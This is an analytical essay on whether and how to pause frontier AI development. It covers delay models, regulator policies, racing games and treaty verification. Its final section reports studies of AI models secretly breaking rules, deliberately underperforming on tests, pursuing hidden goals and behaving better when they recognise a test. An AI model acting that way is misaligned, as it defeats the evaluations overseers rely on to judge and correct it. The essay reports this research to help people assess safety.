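The longest delays are in the middle of the table or left of the middle, where research cuts the risk at a moderate rate. A long wait is worthwhile there because research keeps reducing the risk but needs years to do it. When research cuts the risk by 90 per cent a year, it removes most of the risk within two years. At only 1 per cent a year, more people would die of disease and old age during the wait than the research would save.

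Few people would want to launch a superintelligence with a 69 per cent chance of killing everyone, however slow safety research was. The model's 69 per cent cut-off comes from giving full weight to lives of 1,400 years. A discount rate of 3 per cent a year lowers it to 37 per cent. Discounting also lengthens the best delay from 9.4 to 11.3 years when the starting risk is 50 per cent and safety progress is 10 per cent a year. Concern for future generations would usually favour still longer delays.

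### Pausing with a finished system

Safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate. Before AGI exists, researchers can only study weaker models and guess which methods will carry over. Once a finished system exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of very fast progress lasting weeks or months, then about a year of fast progress. Over the following years, he expects progress to return to roughly its earlier rate as researchers run out of easier problems, and eventually to become very slow.

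The cut-offs in the table show why this pattern favours a short pause. Suppose a finished system has a 40 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if launched. A year of work would halve the risk, but after that, further work would cut the remaining risk by only 5 per cent a year. During the first year the cut-off is 3 per cent, so the developer should wait. At the end of the year the risk is 20 per cent, but the cut-off has risen to 32 per cent, so the developer should launch. The system is still very dangerous, but more waiting would reduce the risk too slowly to justify the delay.

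In Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause often lasts months or a few years. He advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that if the planner can also choose how quickly to reach AGI, it is often best to get there faster and save time for the stage that follows.

Bostrom also models the case where nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. Its starting risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1 and 99 per cent, averaging 50. Developers test it whenever safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing a test equals the risk at that moment. By the first test, safety work has lowered the average risk to 40 per cent. Passing would lower the estimate to 24 per cent, and failing would raise it to 64.

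One such test can't distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one, but repeated failures would reveal a very dangerous system. The best plan is therefore to launch early if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. The benefit of testing disappears if the company has already fixed the launch date.

### Limiting both risk and delay

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) describes four ways the American government could slow development. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which companies could use their computing power only to serve customers. Another is to set minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for safety research, and leave the rest for building more capable models. Companies would have to publish the safety research, so they would gain little by disguising other work as safety. The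 government could also bar companies from using models less than about nine months old to help develop new ones.

The group thinks the best regime, if a government could run it well, would limit the risk itself. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep it below, for example, 1 per cent a month. A company could advance quickly when it had good evidence of safety but would have to slow down otherwise. Fixed shares of computing power would mostly add time at lower levels of capability, where the group thinks extra time is less valuable.

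A limit of 1 per cent a month is very high by the standards of other industries. The AI Futures Project points out that American aviation rules allow no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It also warns that companies would pressure the assessors and that a government could use their judgements to punish a company it disliked.

Gan examines whether a regulator could promise both a cap on risk and a limit on delay. He models the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. He uses the AI Futures Project's figures, which the group offered "for the sake of example". At full speed this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of losing control of AI. Capping the risk would reduce that chance to about 40 per cent. The regulator can allow 12 months of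 delay, because the AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped.

Gan uses the fall from 75 to 40 per cent to infer how productive safety research would have to be. He treats the capped-risk case as a 12-month pause at the start, with the usual 5 per cent of computing power going to safety. Each month of research must then cut every later hazard by 8.3 per cent to produce the 40 per cent figure. He then assumes that putting all computing power into safety would make research 2.74 times as fast, which would halve the hazard every 2.9 months.

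The ceiling in his scenario is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 per cent for each. With no safety knowledge, simply operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling. Researchers must therefore halve it 5.8 times:

5.8 × 2.9 months ≈ 17.2 months (using unrounded figures)

The regulator has 30 months available, 18 at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. The safety research would take 17.2 months at the productivity Gan assumes, but 34 months at half that productivity. The break-even point is 17.2 ÷ 30, or 0.57 of the assumed productivity. Below it, no rule can meet the limits on both risk and delay, even if the company devotes all its computing power to safety for the whole 30 months. The regulator would have to accept more risk or more delay, or find a less dangerous way to build the final model.

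A company that stayed exactly at the monthly ceiling for 30 months would run a 77 per cent cumulative risk of catastrophe. The policies that do much better in Gan's model keep the hazard well below the ceiling most of the time.

### Learn, then replay

Under Gan's proposed policy, the company first spends up to a year putting all its computing power into safety research and building nothing more capable. It then follows the same 18-month path it would have taken at full speed, reaching each level of capability up to a year later.

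This works in the model because computing power doubles every six months. After a year the company has four times as much, so it can repeat its original development with 12.5 per cent of its computing power instead of 50, and use the other 87.5 per cent for safety. Without the regulator, the company could use that extra power to develop faster, but the regulator holds it to the original pace.

A regulator can be sure of keeping both promises this way if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan assumes. The policy leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe at that threshold and a 2 per cent chance at the productivity Gan assumes. Gan doesn't know whether some other policy could keep both promises if productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 times the assumed level.

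Customers receive no service until month 30, so they lose all the value they would have received over the first two years and 13 per cent of it over five. If the regulator could rule out research productivity below the assumed level, a less restrictive plan would be enough. The company would spend 7.5 months learning and then leave 39 per cent of its computing power for customers. Customers would lose about half the two-year value and 4.1 per cent of the five-year value, and the risk of catastrophe would be 8 per cent. Better evidence about safety research would therefore let the company keep the same promises with a smaller loss to customers.

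These figures follow from the AI Futures Project's example and from Gan's further assumptions, such as how fast computing power grows. As Gan says, they are not estimates of what would happen. The weakest assumption is probably the jump from using 5 per cent of computing power for safety to using all of it. Nobody has tried this, and a company might run out of capable researchers or good experiments long before it ran out of chips.

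Learn-then-replay also requires that knowledge from early models help make later ones safe. If half of that knowledge did not carry over to the final model, the policy would meet the limits on both risk and delay only if safety research were more productive than Gan assumes. The conclusion that depends least on his numbers is that a strict limit on risk can conflict with a short limit on delay, and that whether both can be met depends on a quantity nobody has measured.

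His results also show the danger of slowing down without learning. If safety research achieves nothing, reserving shares of computing power for customers and safety raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Forcing developers to work with older models raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the extra time comes near the end, when the models in operation are most dangerous.

### Whether to pause early or late

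In Gan's basic scenario, a year-long pause is best at the start. It moves the computing power for capability research into safety and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent. Knowledge gained at the start reduces every later hazard, and waiting adds little risk because the first model is fairly safe. A pause near the end helps less because less danger is left to prevent and the current model is dangerous to keep running. If a company paused while keeping its usual 5 per cent share for safety, the pause would increase the risk from month 15.9 onwards.

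Bostrom prefers a pause near the end, when researchers can study the finished system. Gan tests part of this argument by assuming that, as models improve, safety research becomes three times as productive. Under that assumption, the best time to pause is still the start. If half the early knowledge is also lost along the way, the best time moves to month 9.2, but pausing then only reduces the risk to 27 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for pausing immediately.

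The larger difference is in what Gan and Bostrom assume about an unlaunched system. In Gan's scenario, if a company reached the final model at full speed and merely kept it running for a month, the chance of catastrophe in that month would be 45 per cent, so a long pause at that point would be disastrous. In Bostrom's model, the catastrophe can come only from the launch, so the main harm of waiting is that people keep dying of other causes. He also considers a version in which near-AGI systems make the world more dangerous, but they only double the yearly death rate, from 1 in 40 to 1 in 20.

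Bostrom's case for a late pause depends on whether developers can keep a finished system contained while they study it. If they can, his argument is strong, because tests on the actual system are more informative than tests on its predecessors. Otherwise, developers have to do the safety work before they build the system.

Gan's and Bostrom's advice also differs less than it appears to. Gan's "start" is the point at which AI can fully automate software engineering, and the median forecasts of the AI Futures Project's members for this range from 2027 to 2030. Gan does not compare a pause today with a pause in ten years, and a pause at his starting point might still come late in the longer process that Bostrom describes. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing would be right by then, but its members disagree about how much good it would do today.

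### How much developers spend on safety

A company could also do more safety research without delaying new models, by taking computing power from its customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, applies the same scenario to this choice. If customers give up 11.5 per cent of the services they would otherwise receive during the 18 months, mostly at the beginning, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent. If the risk at full speed were 25 per cent, it would fall to 14 per cent.

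That is a substantial gain for the loss of about two months' worth of services, and a company could not refuse it by arguing that a rival would overtake it in capability. The company could still lose revenue it needs to keep up. A 51 per cent risk is also far above the 8 per cent that remains under learn-then-replay, although that policy deprives customers of much more service. In this scenario, risk falls most when both more time and more computing power are devoted to safety.

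Whether customers or capability research should supply the computing power depends on how much of capability research's share customers could use once development ends. If they could use most of it, delaying the end of development would lose more than taking computing power from customers now. If they could not, capability research should give up some of its share too.

The 5 per cent share for safety at full speed is also an assumption. The published figures that Gan cites are mostly promises and recommendations. In 2023 OpenAI pledged that over four years it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence. If a company's computing power quadruples every year, as in Gan's scenario, 20 per cent of today's total is 5 per cent of next year's and 1.25 per cent of the following year's. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least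 a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

Gan also reports that, according to one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73 per cent of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. A company could spend nearly all of that share on building more capable models, so the figure doesn't show how much goes to safety. Unless developers publish the safety share, outsiders can't tell whether 5 per cent is too high or too low. Even then, the share would depend on what counts as safety, because a method for making a model follow instructions may also make it more useful and therefore more profitable.

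### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Gan's regulator has to choose a policy before knowing how productive safety research is. Koh and Sanguanmoo instead study a regulator facing a company that may know more than it does and be more willing to gamble. In their model, people learn both by doing and by waiting, and nobody can reverse an expansion of the technology.

One proposal is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator first works out how far it would expand the technology over time if it were in charge and had only its own information. It then makes that path the company's upper limit and revises it as evidence arrives.

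Suppose the regulator lets a company double the scale of its models this year and will decide on the next doubling after seeing the results. If the company knows nothing more than the regulator, it scales up to the limit, and society gets the result the regulator would have chosen. If the company has found private evidence of danger, it may stop earlier. In the model, the company gives the possible harm no more weight relative to the gains than society does, so evidence bad enough to stop the company is also bad enough for society to want it to stop.

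The outcome is therefore never worse, on average, than if the regulator had controlled the technology itself. No other policy can guarantee more, because the company might have no extra information. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this the best worst-case guarantee, and it holds however the company learns and however much it likes to gamble. A fixed limit would lose part of the benefit because it wouldn't change with what the regulator discovers later. In a version of the model with a limited number of technology levels, the adaptive limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon.

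The guarantee only compares policies, so even the regulator's best path could lead to catastrophe if it has poor information. The argument also fails if a company slows down for reasons that are bad for society, perhaps because it would earn little from a useful medical system. And the model has only one company, so it leaves out competitors in other countries that might ignore the limit.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's main result concerns learning, but they show that it still holds when extra time also lets people reduce the harm. Their advice then resembles Bostrom's on testing, since he too favors a rule that responds to evidence over a date chosen in advance. Such a rule is harder to enforce than a fixed date, because a company can dispute what the evidence means.

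### How a pause could backfire

In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that pausing AI development would make safety research less productive, because researchers learn most by working with capable models. She also warned that development might jump when the pause ended and that work might move to less careful countries.

The need for capable models in safety research was a stronger objection to a pause in 2023 than it is now. A pause stops the training of better models, but researchers can still study the ones they have. Amodei thinks safety researchers already achieve much more with current models than they could with earlier ones. In Gan's model, the prospect of better research tools later is not enough on its own to justify postponing a pause. The objection remains serious for a pause lasting decades, because researchers might eventually learn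 all they could from the existing models.

Capability could jump after a pause because companies may keep buying chips during it. Even if they used those chips to serve customers in the meantime, they could switch them to training as soon as the pause ended. Bostrom adds that better algorithms could accumulate too. After such a jump, the world would have had no chance to adapt to the models in between.

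In Gan's analysis of this jump, a year-long pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if safety research achieves nothing. The company resumes with more computing power and passes quickly through the later levels, so it spends less time operating its more dangerous models. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the chance of catastrophe. But these results assume that making the same advance faster adds no step hazard. If haste makes developers skip tests or miss warning signs, the jump could make an early pause harmful too.

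Governments could answer this objection by also limiting the pace of development after a pause. Learn-then-replay does this by holding the company to its original schedule. Enforcing such a limit would be hard, particularly between countries. The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could provide years or even decades of extra time, but that computing power left unused under it could lead to very rapid development if the agreement collapsed.

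Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. A pause that comes too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to accept one later. A government might exempt military projects and so move AI research into secret programmes. Badly written rules might keep safety staff busy with paperwork without reducing any danger. He doesn't estimate how likely these harms are, and he acknowledges that calls for a pause can also have good effects, such as more money for safety research. The list is a reason to examine how a particular pause would work, but it can't show that pauses do more harm than good.

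The effects of a pause depend heavily on its design. A company with a lead over its rivals can stop for a few months without any new law or international inspectors. Its pause ends when a rival catches up, which may be too soon to achieve much. A government can impose a longer pause, with a greater risk that work moves to the armed forces or abroad. An international ban with effective inspections would leave fewer places for the work to go, but Bostrom worries that it could require oppressive enforcement and become permanent.

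A pause could become permanent without anyone choosing that. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. On each planned launch date, the same reasoning may make another short delay seem sensible. The people in charge may also be healthy enough to wait, even if many others are not. A law could reduce this danger by ending the pause on a fixed date unless the legislature votes to renew it, but that date might arrive before researchers know enough to resume safely.

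## Models of competition: whether one developer should slow down alone

A company that slows down alone gives its rivals time to overtake it. If they are less careful, its restraint could put the world in more danger. Safety-minded developers often give this as their reason for staying at the frontier, but whether it is a good reason depends on how rivals respond.

### Someone else will build it

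Anthropic argues that powerful AI is coming regardless, so careful developers should be at the front. This argument has four premises: that other developers would carry on if the careful one stopped, that the careful developer is safer than they are, that being in front lets it influence how they behave, and that its entry doesn't speed up the race much.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that three developers are equally likely to build powerful AI first, and that each would have a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 20 per cent. A fourth developer with a risk of only 10 per cent joins them and has a one-in-four chance of being first. The total risk falls:

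0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 10% = 17.5%

But a new competitor may make everyone hurry. If its entry adds three percentage points to each developer's risk, including its own, the total risk is 20.5 per cent, so its entry does harm, because the total would have been 20 per cent without it. The break-even increase is 2.5 points, which is the newcomer's chance of being first multiplied by its ten-point safety advantage. If its own risk were 15 per cent, the break-even would be only 1.25 points. If instead its example lowered each rival's risk by two points, the break-even would rise to four.

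The example assumes that only the first developer's AI can cause a catastrophe. If each of the four eventually built a system that could cause one on its own, the fourth developer would add to the danger however careful it was. Three independent risks of 20 per cent give a 49 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe, and a fourth risk of 10 per cent raises that to 54 per cent. The fourth developer could then help only by influencing the others or by using its AI to defend against theirs, as Pachocki of OpenAI proposes.

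Every developer can also believe that it is more careful than the others. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "Saviour's Trap", in which a player that expects its own AI to be safer has an extra reason to build it first. If four developers each put their own risk at 10 per cent and everyone else's at 20, each would think its participation made the outcome safer, but they could not all be right.

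A developer already in the race has to decide whether to slow down. Suppose the careful developer slows down, which cuts its own risk to 5 per cent but also its chance of being first to one in ten. If its rivals change nothing, the total risk rises from 17.5 to 18.5 per cent. Slowing down can still be right if the rivals hurry less because it is no longer pressing them. A fall of 1.2 percentage points in each rival's risk would be enough.

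### How competition wears away safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team decides how much safety to give up for speed. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. That AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team builds a safe AI. The number *e*, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing, and when it is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

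Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could gain by changing only its own. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the risk of disaster with *n* teams is 1 − μ ÷ (*e* × *n*), or zero if μ is at least *e* × *n*. More teams raise the risk because a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many teams compete, but the team suffers from the cut only if it wins, which is less likely in a large field.

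Their formulas give these risks of disaster when μ is 2 and *e* is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk of disaster because teams can tell when they need to gamble. A team that knows it is weak also knows it has little chance of winning unless it cuts safety. If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by *e*. When *e* is 1, a lead of 0.3 results in a 70 per cent chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 or more allows complete safety.

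Lower enmity always reduces the risk. With five teams that know nothing about capabilities, halving *e* cuts the risk from 60 to 20 per cent. Adding teams raises the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. A larger field then makes it more likely that a strong team wins, and strong teams don't need to cut corners. With μ at 5 and *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 to 1.3 per cent.

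Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about the number of firms using a different model. In their model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, the firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

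A firm can rationally join a race to build AGI even if it would rather nobody ran it. In an invented example, the race carries a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe. A firm gains 10 if it wins safely and loses 20 in a catastrophe, whoever causes it. Even certain victory would be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2, so the firm would rather nobody built AGI. But if three rivals are racing anyway, staying out is worth −8, while joining with a one-in-four chance of winning is worth −6.5.

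Making the catastrophe ten times worse would not change that decision, because the firm would suffer it whether or not it entered. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, players also race however large the shared disaster is. The size of the disaster does matter if the firm's own entry adds to the risk. If the catastrophe means a loss of 20, the firm should stay out when its entry raises the probability of catastrophe by more than 6.7 percentage points, and if the loss is 200, the limit falls to 0.7 points. A company that calls the danger enormous therefore needs good evidence that joining the race adds almost nothing to the risk.

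Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a case for slowing down first. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of them work, a company that can credibly commit to slower, safer development gives its competitors reason to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A cautious government-backed project could have the same effect. This is the closest thing to formal support for the bet that a careful developer improves the race, but it depends on rivals believing the commitment, and a public project doesn't need the revenue that pushes a private company to hurry.

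In other results, giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI but can also make the outcome safer when there are few firms, so restricting computing power may sometimes backfire. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can even cause delay, because firms may hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments, although the advantage of being first can also make them deploy AI too early.

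*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the incentive to race into impatience, the danger a company imposes on others, and the contest for the prize. An agreement between companies could end the contest, but it would not by itself make them care about harm to the public.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each side would slow down if it were sure the other would. Players in a prisoner's dilemma therefore need someone to enforce an agreement, while players in an assurance game mainly need to trust each other.

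*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the probability of catastrophe determines which game the players are in. Ann and Ben's payoffs (15 for building a safe AI first, −85 for a catastrophe and 0 if nobody builds) can illustrate this. Suppose losing to a rival with a safe AI is worth −15 and, if both build, each has an even chance of winning.

| What happens | Your payoff at 10% risk | Your payoff at 20% risk |
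|---|---|---|
| Neither side builds | 0 | 0 |
| Only you build | 5 | −5 |
| Both build | −8.5 | −17 |
| Only your rival builds | −22 | −29 |

If your rival builds, you do better by building too, at either level of risk. If your rival holds back, you do better by building when the risk is 10 per cent and by holding back when it is 20. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma at 10 per cent and an assurance game at 20. The threshold between them is 15 per cent, the same break-even risk as when Ann and Ben had no rivals. It would be 10 per cent if catastrophe were nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50 if they were equally large. A commenter on the essay points out that a leader who hopes AI will save them from ageing may value winning very highly, which would raise the threshold.

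How bad it is to lose doesn't affect the point at which the game changes, but it does affect how much trust an assurance game requires. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent and losing is worth −15, a developer should hold back only if it is at least 71 per cent sure its rival will too. If losing were worth −60, it would need to be at least 86 per cent sure. A higher risk of catastrophe reduces the trust required. At 40 per cent risk, with losing still worth −15, being 27 per cent sure would be enough.

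*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to countries that must either pause completely or race at a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary of that work, concludes that racing is not always the best choice, even for a purely self-interested country. The model also suggests that timing matters, because a country that knows it will win has more reason to race than one that can't tell who is ahead.

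### When rivals can watch and respond

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the teams choose once and cannot react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which could stand for progress in alignment research, rises at a fixed rate *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the more advanced firm passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

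A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. If both firms race instead of keeping level with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*) × (α − β). If only one slows down, its profits grow more slowly by (1 − *g*) × α, because its rival's progress keeps lowering them at the same rate. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two amounts with the hazard of racing.

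In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, so the hazard thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If the hazard is below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain a shared slowdown. Between 0.5 and 1, they might race or slow down together, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 1, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never did.

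The same example, with a hazard of 0.9, gives a rough answer to whether one firm should slow down first. Suppose a firm with a small lead slows to the pace of safety progress and lets its rival catch up. If the rival keeps racing, the leader's payoff is 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 it would get by racing from the start. If the rival also slows down, the leader's payoff is about 0.370. Slowing first is worthwhile if the rival is more than about 17 per cent likely to follow. This counts only the firm's own profits, so including harm to everyone else would strengthen the case for slowing first.

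In the model, however, the leader keeps racing if capability is already far beyond the safety threshold. Slowing down would mean waiting a long time for safety to catch up, losing growth and remaining exposed to disaster throughout. Firms that want to cooperate should therefore do so before their capabilities get far beyond what they can make safe.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, competition advances AI only to a limited extent. If each finds out only after a delay, each would rather stop second, and both may race until disaster is certain. Every equilibrium also ends in disaster when each firm strongly suspects that the other will never stop. If they trust each other moderately, they may either stop immediately or race to the end.

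*Racing to the Precipice* models a single final sprint, in which knowing a rival's progress raises the danger. A team that learns its rival is close has reason to cut corners, and there is no later round in which anyone can respond. When competition lasts several years, the same knowledge generally makes cooperation easier, because a company that can see its rival speeding up can threaten to do the same, which gives the rival a reason not to start. AI companies train one model after another, so long-term competition probably describes them better, at least until one of them believes the next model will decide the race.

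Secrecy weakens that threat. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that develops models internally before releasing them can build a lead that its rival discovers too late. The safer the firms think racing is, the shorter this delay in discovery must be for them to keep cooperating. If the hazard is constant above the safety threshold and the other parameters stay the same, the longest delay that allows cooperation is about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies to shorten the delay.

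### Which game the players are in

The Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma because everyone might be safer if all the labs slowed down, but any lab that slowed down alone would risk losing. Both conditions also hold in an assurance game, so watching companies race can't show which of the two games they are in.

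Their leaders' statements don't settle it either. Fudenberg and Koh recount a January 2026 exchange in which Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked if he would support a pause that all the leading companies joined. He replied, "I think so", and Amodei agreed that it would be better for the world. But players in a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer a joint pause to a joint race. A company's support for regulation is ambiguous too, since common rules relieve the pressure on every company and might also protect established ones from newcomers.

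A company's behavior when it believes its rivals have stopped would be better evidence of which game it is in. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would carry on in secret if it could, so it would resist inspection, while one in an assurance game would have little to hide and much to gain from being believed. A company could show which game it is in by opening its internal training to inspectors, or by signing a binding promise to stop that takes effect when its rivals sign. Its private estimates of the danger and of the value of winning would also help.

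For the United States and China, the equivalent evidence would be whether either government slowed down after the other had verifiably done so. A short, reversible slowdown would test this while limiting the potential losses. Their leaders' beliefs about what the winner would gain also matter. Aschenbrenner, quoted in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), thinks superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". The paper replies that the winner may not gain such dominance, and that racing increases the risk of both nuclear conflict and AI catastrophe.

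One of the two governments might think the risk high enough that it would stop if its rival did, while the rival would still prefer to win. Because governments act on what they believe about the danger, convincing evidence of it could turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game even if the technology stayed the same.

### The American lead

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that America led China in raw capability by about four to eight months. China would need a year to catch up after an American halt, and Gan uses that year as his deadline. It is longer than the current gap because Chinese companies learn from American ones, by training on the outputs of their models and by adopting their algorithms. These are one group's judgements, and Axios reports fears that Chinese models, which anyone can download, are closing the gap.

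A country's lead in AI is useful for safety only if the country keeps it. American companies cannot yet stop a determined government from stealing their models, so racing ahead might give China the same capabilities soon afterwards. The AI Futures Project thinks slowing down while improving security could even leave America with a larger lead at the most dangerous levels of capability.

The American lead over China also belongs to the country more than to any one company. A company that stopped for six months might fall behind its American competitors well before a Chinese one overtook it. The lead is therefore a stronger reason for national rules that slow all American developers than for one developer to slow down alone.

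### Whether an agreement is possible

In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is very simple, and that if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He could not see how to persuade those countries to stop, given AI's economic and military value and the lack of any way to enforce a deal. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a 2024 passage in which Aschenbrenner called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful".

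Critics reply that Amodei assumed agreement would be difficult instead of testing whether it was. He warns against confident theories about how AI will behave, but governments' responses to an unprecedented danger are hardly easier to predict. The critics doubt that anyone could know China would refuse before a group of countries had seriously bargained with it, or know how governments would react to a clear warning.

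This is a good reply to the claim that agreement is impossible, but it doesn't show that agreement is likely. A company deciding whether to train its next model can't rely on a treaty nobody has negotiated, though it can avoid making one harder to reach. By September Amodei himself was calling for coordinated pacing, which is hard to reconcile with treating any substantial slowdown as untenable.

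### What verification would need

The information inspectors need depends on the rule, and Gan lists the requirements for several rules. To enforce a complete pause, inspectors must establish that no one is using computing power to train or improve models. To enforce minimum shares for customers and safety research, they must decide which work belongs in which category. If companies may use only older models for research, inspectors must know which models the researchers are using. A cap on risk is the hardest to check, because inspectors must estimate the danger.

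The AI Futures Project thinks outside auditors with the same access as employees, backed by legal penalties and whistleblower protection, should be enough to check compliance within one country. Under an agreement between countries, inspectors would have to guard against a government tampering with its own equipment. The group suggests devices that monitor data-centre networks, and modifications that let chips run existing models but not train new ones. Inspectors would also have to find any chips a country had kept outside the agreement.

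Sceptics doubt that this would work for long, because developers could spread their activity over many hidden sites. But a training run needs at least as many chips when it is spread out, and chip factories are hard to hide. Preparation would make an agreement much less disruptive. The AI Futures Project warns that without preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a time to convince the other that it had stopped.

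## Controlled tests: how well developers can check that a model is safe

Inspectors could enforce a cap on risk only if someone could tell how dangerous a model is. The main way to find out is to put the model in staged situations and see what it does. Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that developers have become much better at reducing faults they know about. But they still can't show in advance that a model will behave well in situations nobody has tried, so safety is still not understood in the sense that matters to the bet.

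### What an alignment test measures

An alignment test gives a model a task, some simulated tools and a chance to do something its developer wouldn't want. The model might have to repair a program when the quickest fix is to switch off a security check. Researchers run the scenario many times. A fixed rule, a person or another AI model then grades each run, which gives a failure rate.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests of this kind as a way to measure known risks. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and use, and runs adversarial audits, in which testers search for faults.

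If a model passes every test run, developers can estimate an upper limit on its failure rate, but only for situations like those tested. A model that fails in 1 per cent of such situations has about a one-in-twenty chance of passing 300 independent runs, so developers who see 300 clean runs can be fairly sure that the rate is below 1 per cent. That may be good enough for a model that drafts emails, but it offers little reassurance about one that will carry out millions of tasks, any of which could do lasting damage.

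A model can also pass a safety test for several reasons. It may have learned the general rule its developer intended, or only how to avoid the kinds of trap it met in training. It may lack the skill to do the forbidden thing, or it may have noticed that it is being tested. We can expect good behaviour elsewhere only if it has learned the general rule.

### Training against covert misbehaviour

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They studied covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. They gave two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, written principles against such behaviour and trained them to reason about those principles before acting. They then ran 26 tests that differed greatly from the training and together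 covered more than 180 simulated settings.

The share of runs with a covert action fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. Because the tests were unlike the training, the models must have learned something broader than a list of forbidden actions. The researchers also tried the method on a model they had trained to pursue a hidden goal. The method largely removed the goal, but they still found misbehaviour in further adversarial tests.

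The models' written reasoning often showed that they knew they were in an alignment test. Believing they were being tested made them less likely to take covert actions. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that the improvement came partly from the models recognizing the tests.

### When a model recognises a test

Suppose (with invented numbers) that a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of all tests, researchers will measure a failure rate of 5 per cent. If further training makes it recognise 96 per cent of tests but changes nothing else, the measured rate will fall to 0.4 per cent even though the model is as dangerous as before.

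Newer models more often say that they are being tested. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced awareness of being tested significantly more than earlier models. According to the AI news publication Transformer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra voiced it much more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed still more signs of awareness. Mowshowitz thinks it is safe to assume that, unless OpenAI changes course, later versions will always know when they are in a test.

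A model that recognises a test may still behave just as well outside one. But the Apollo study found that the models it examined behaved differently when they believed they were being tested, so a developer needs evidence that a newer model doesn't do this before relying on its good scores.

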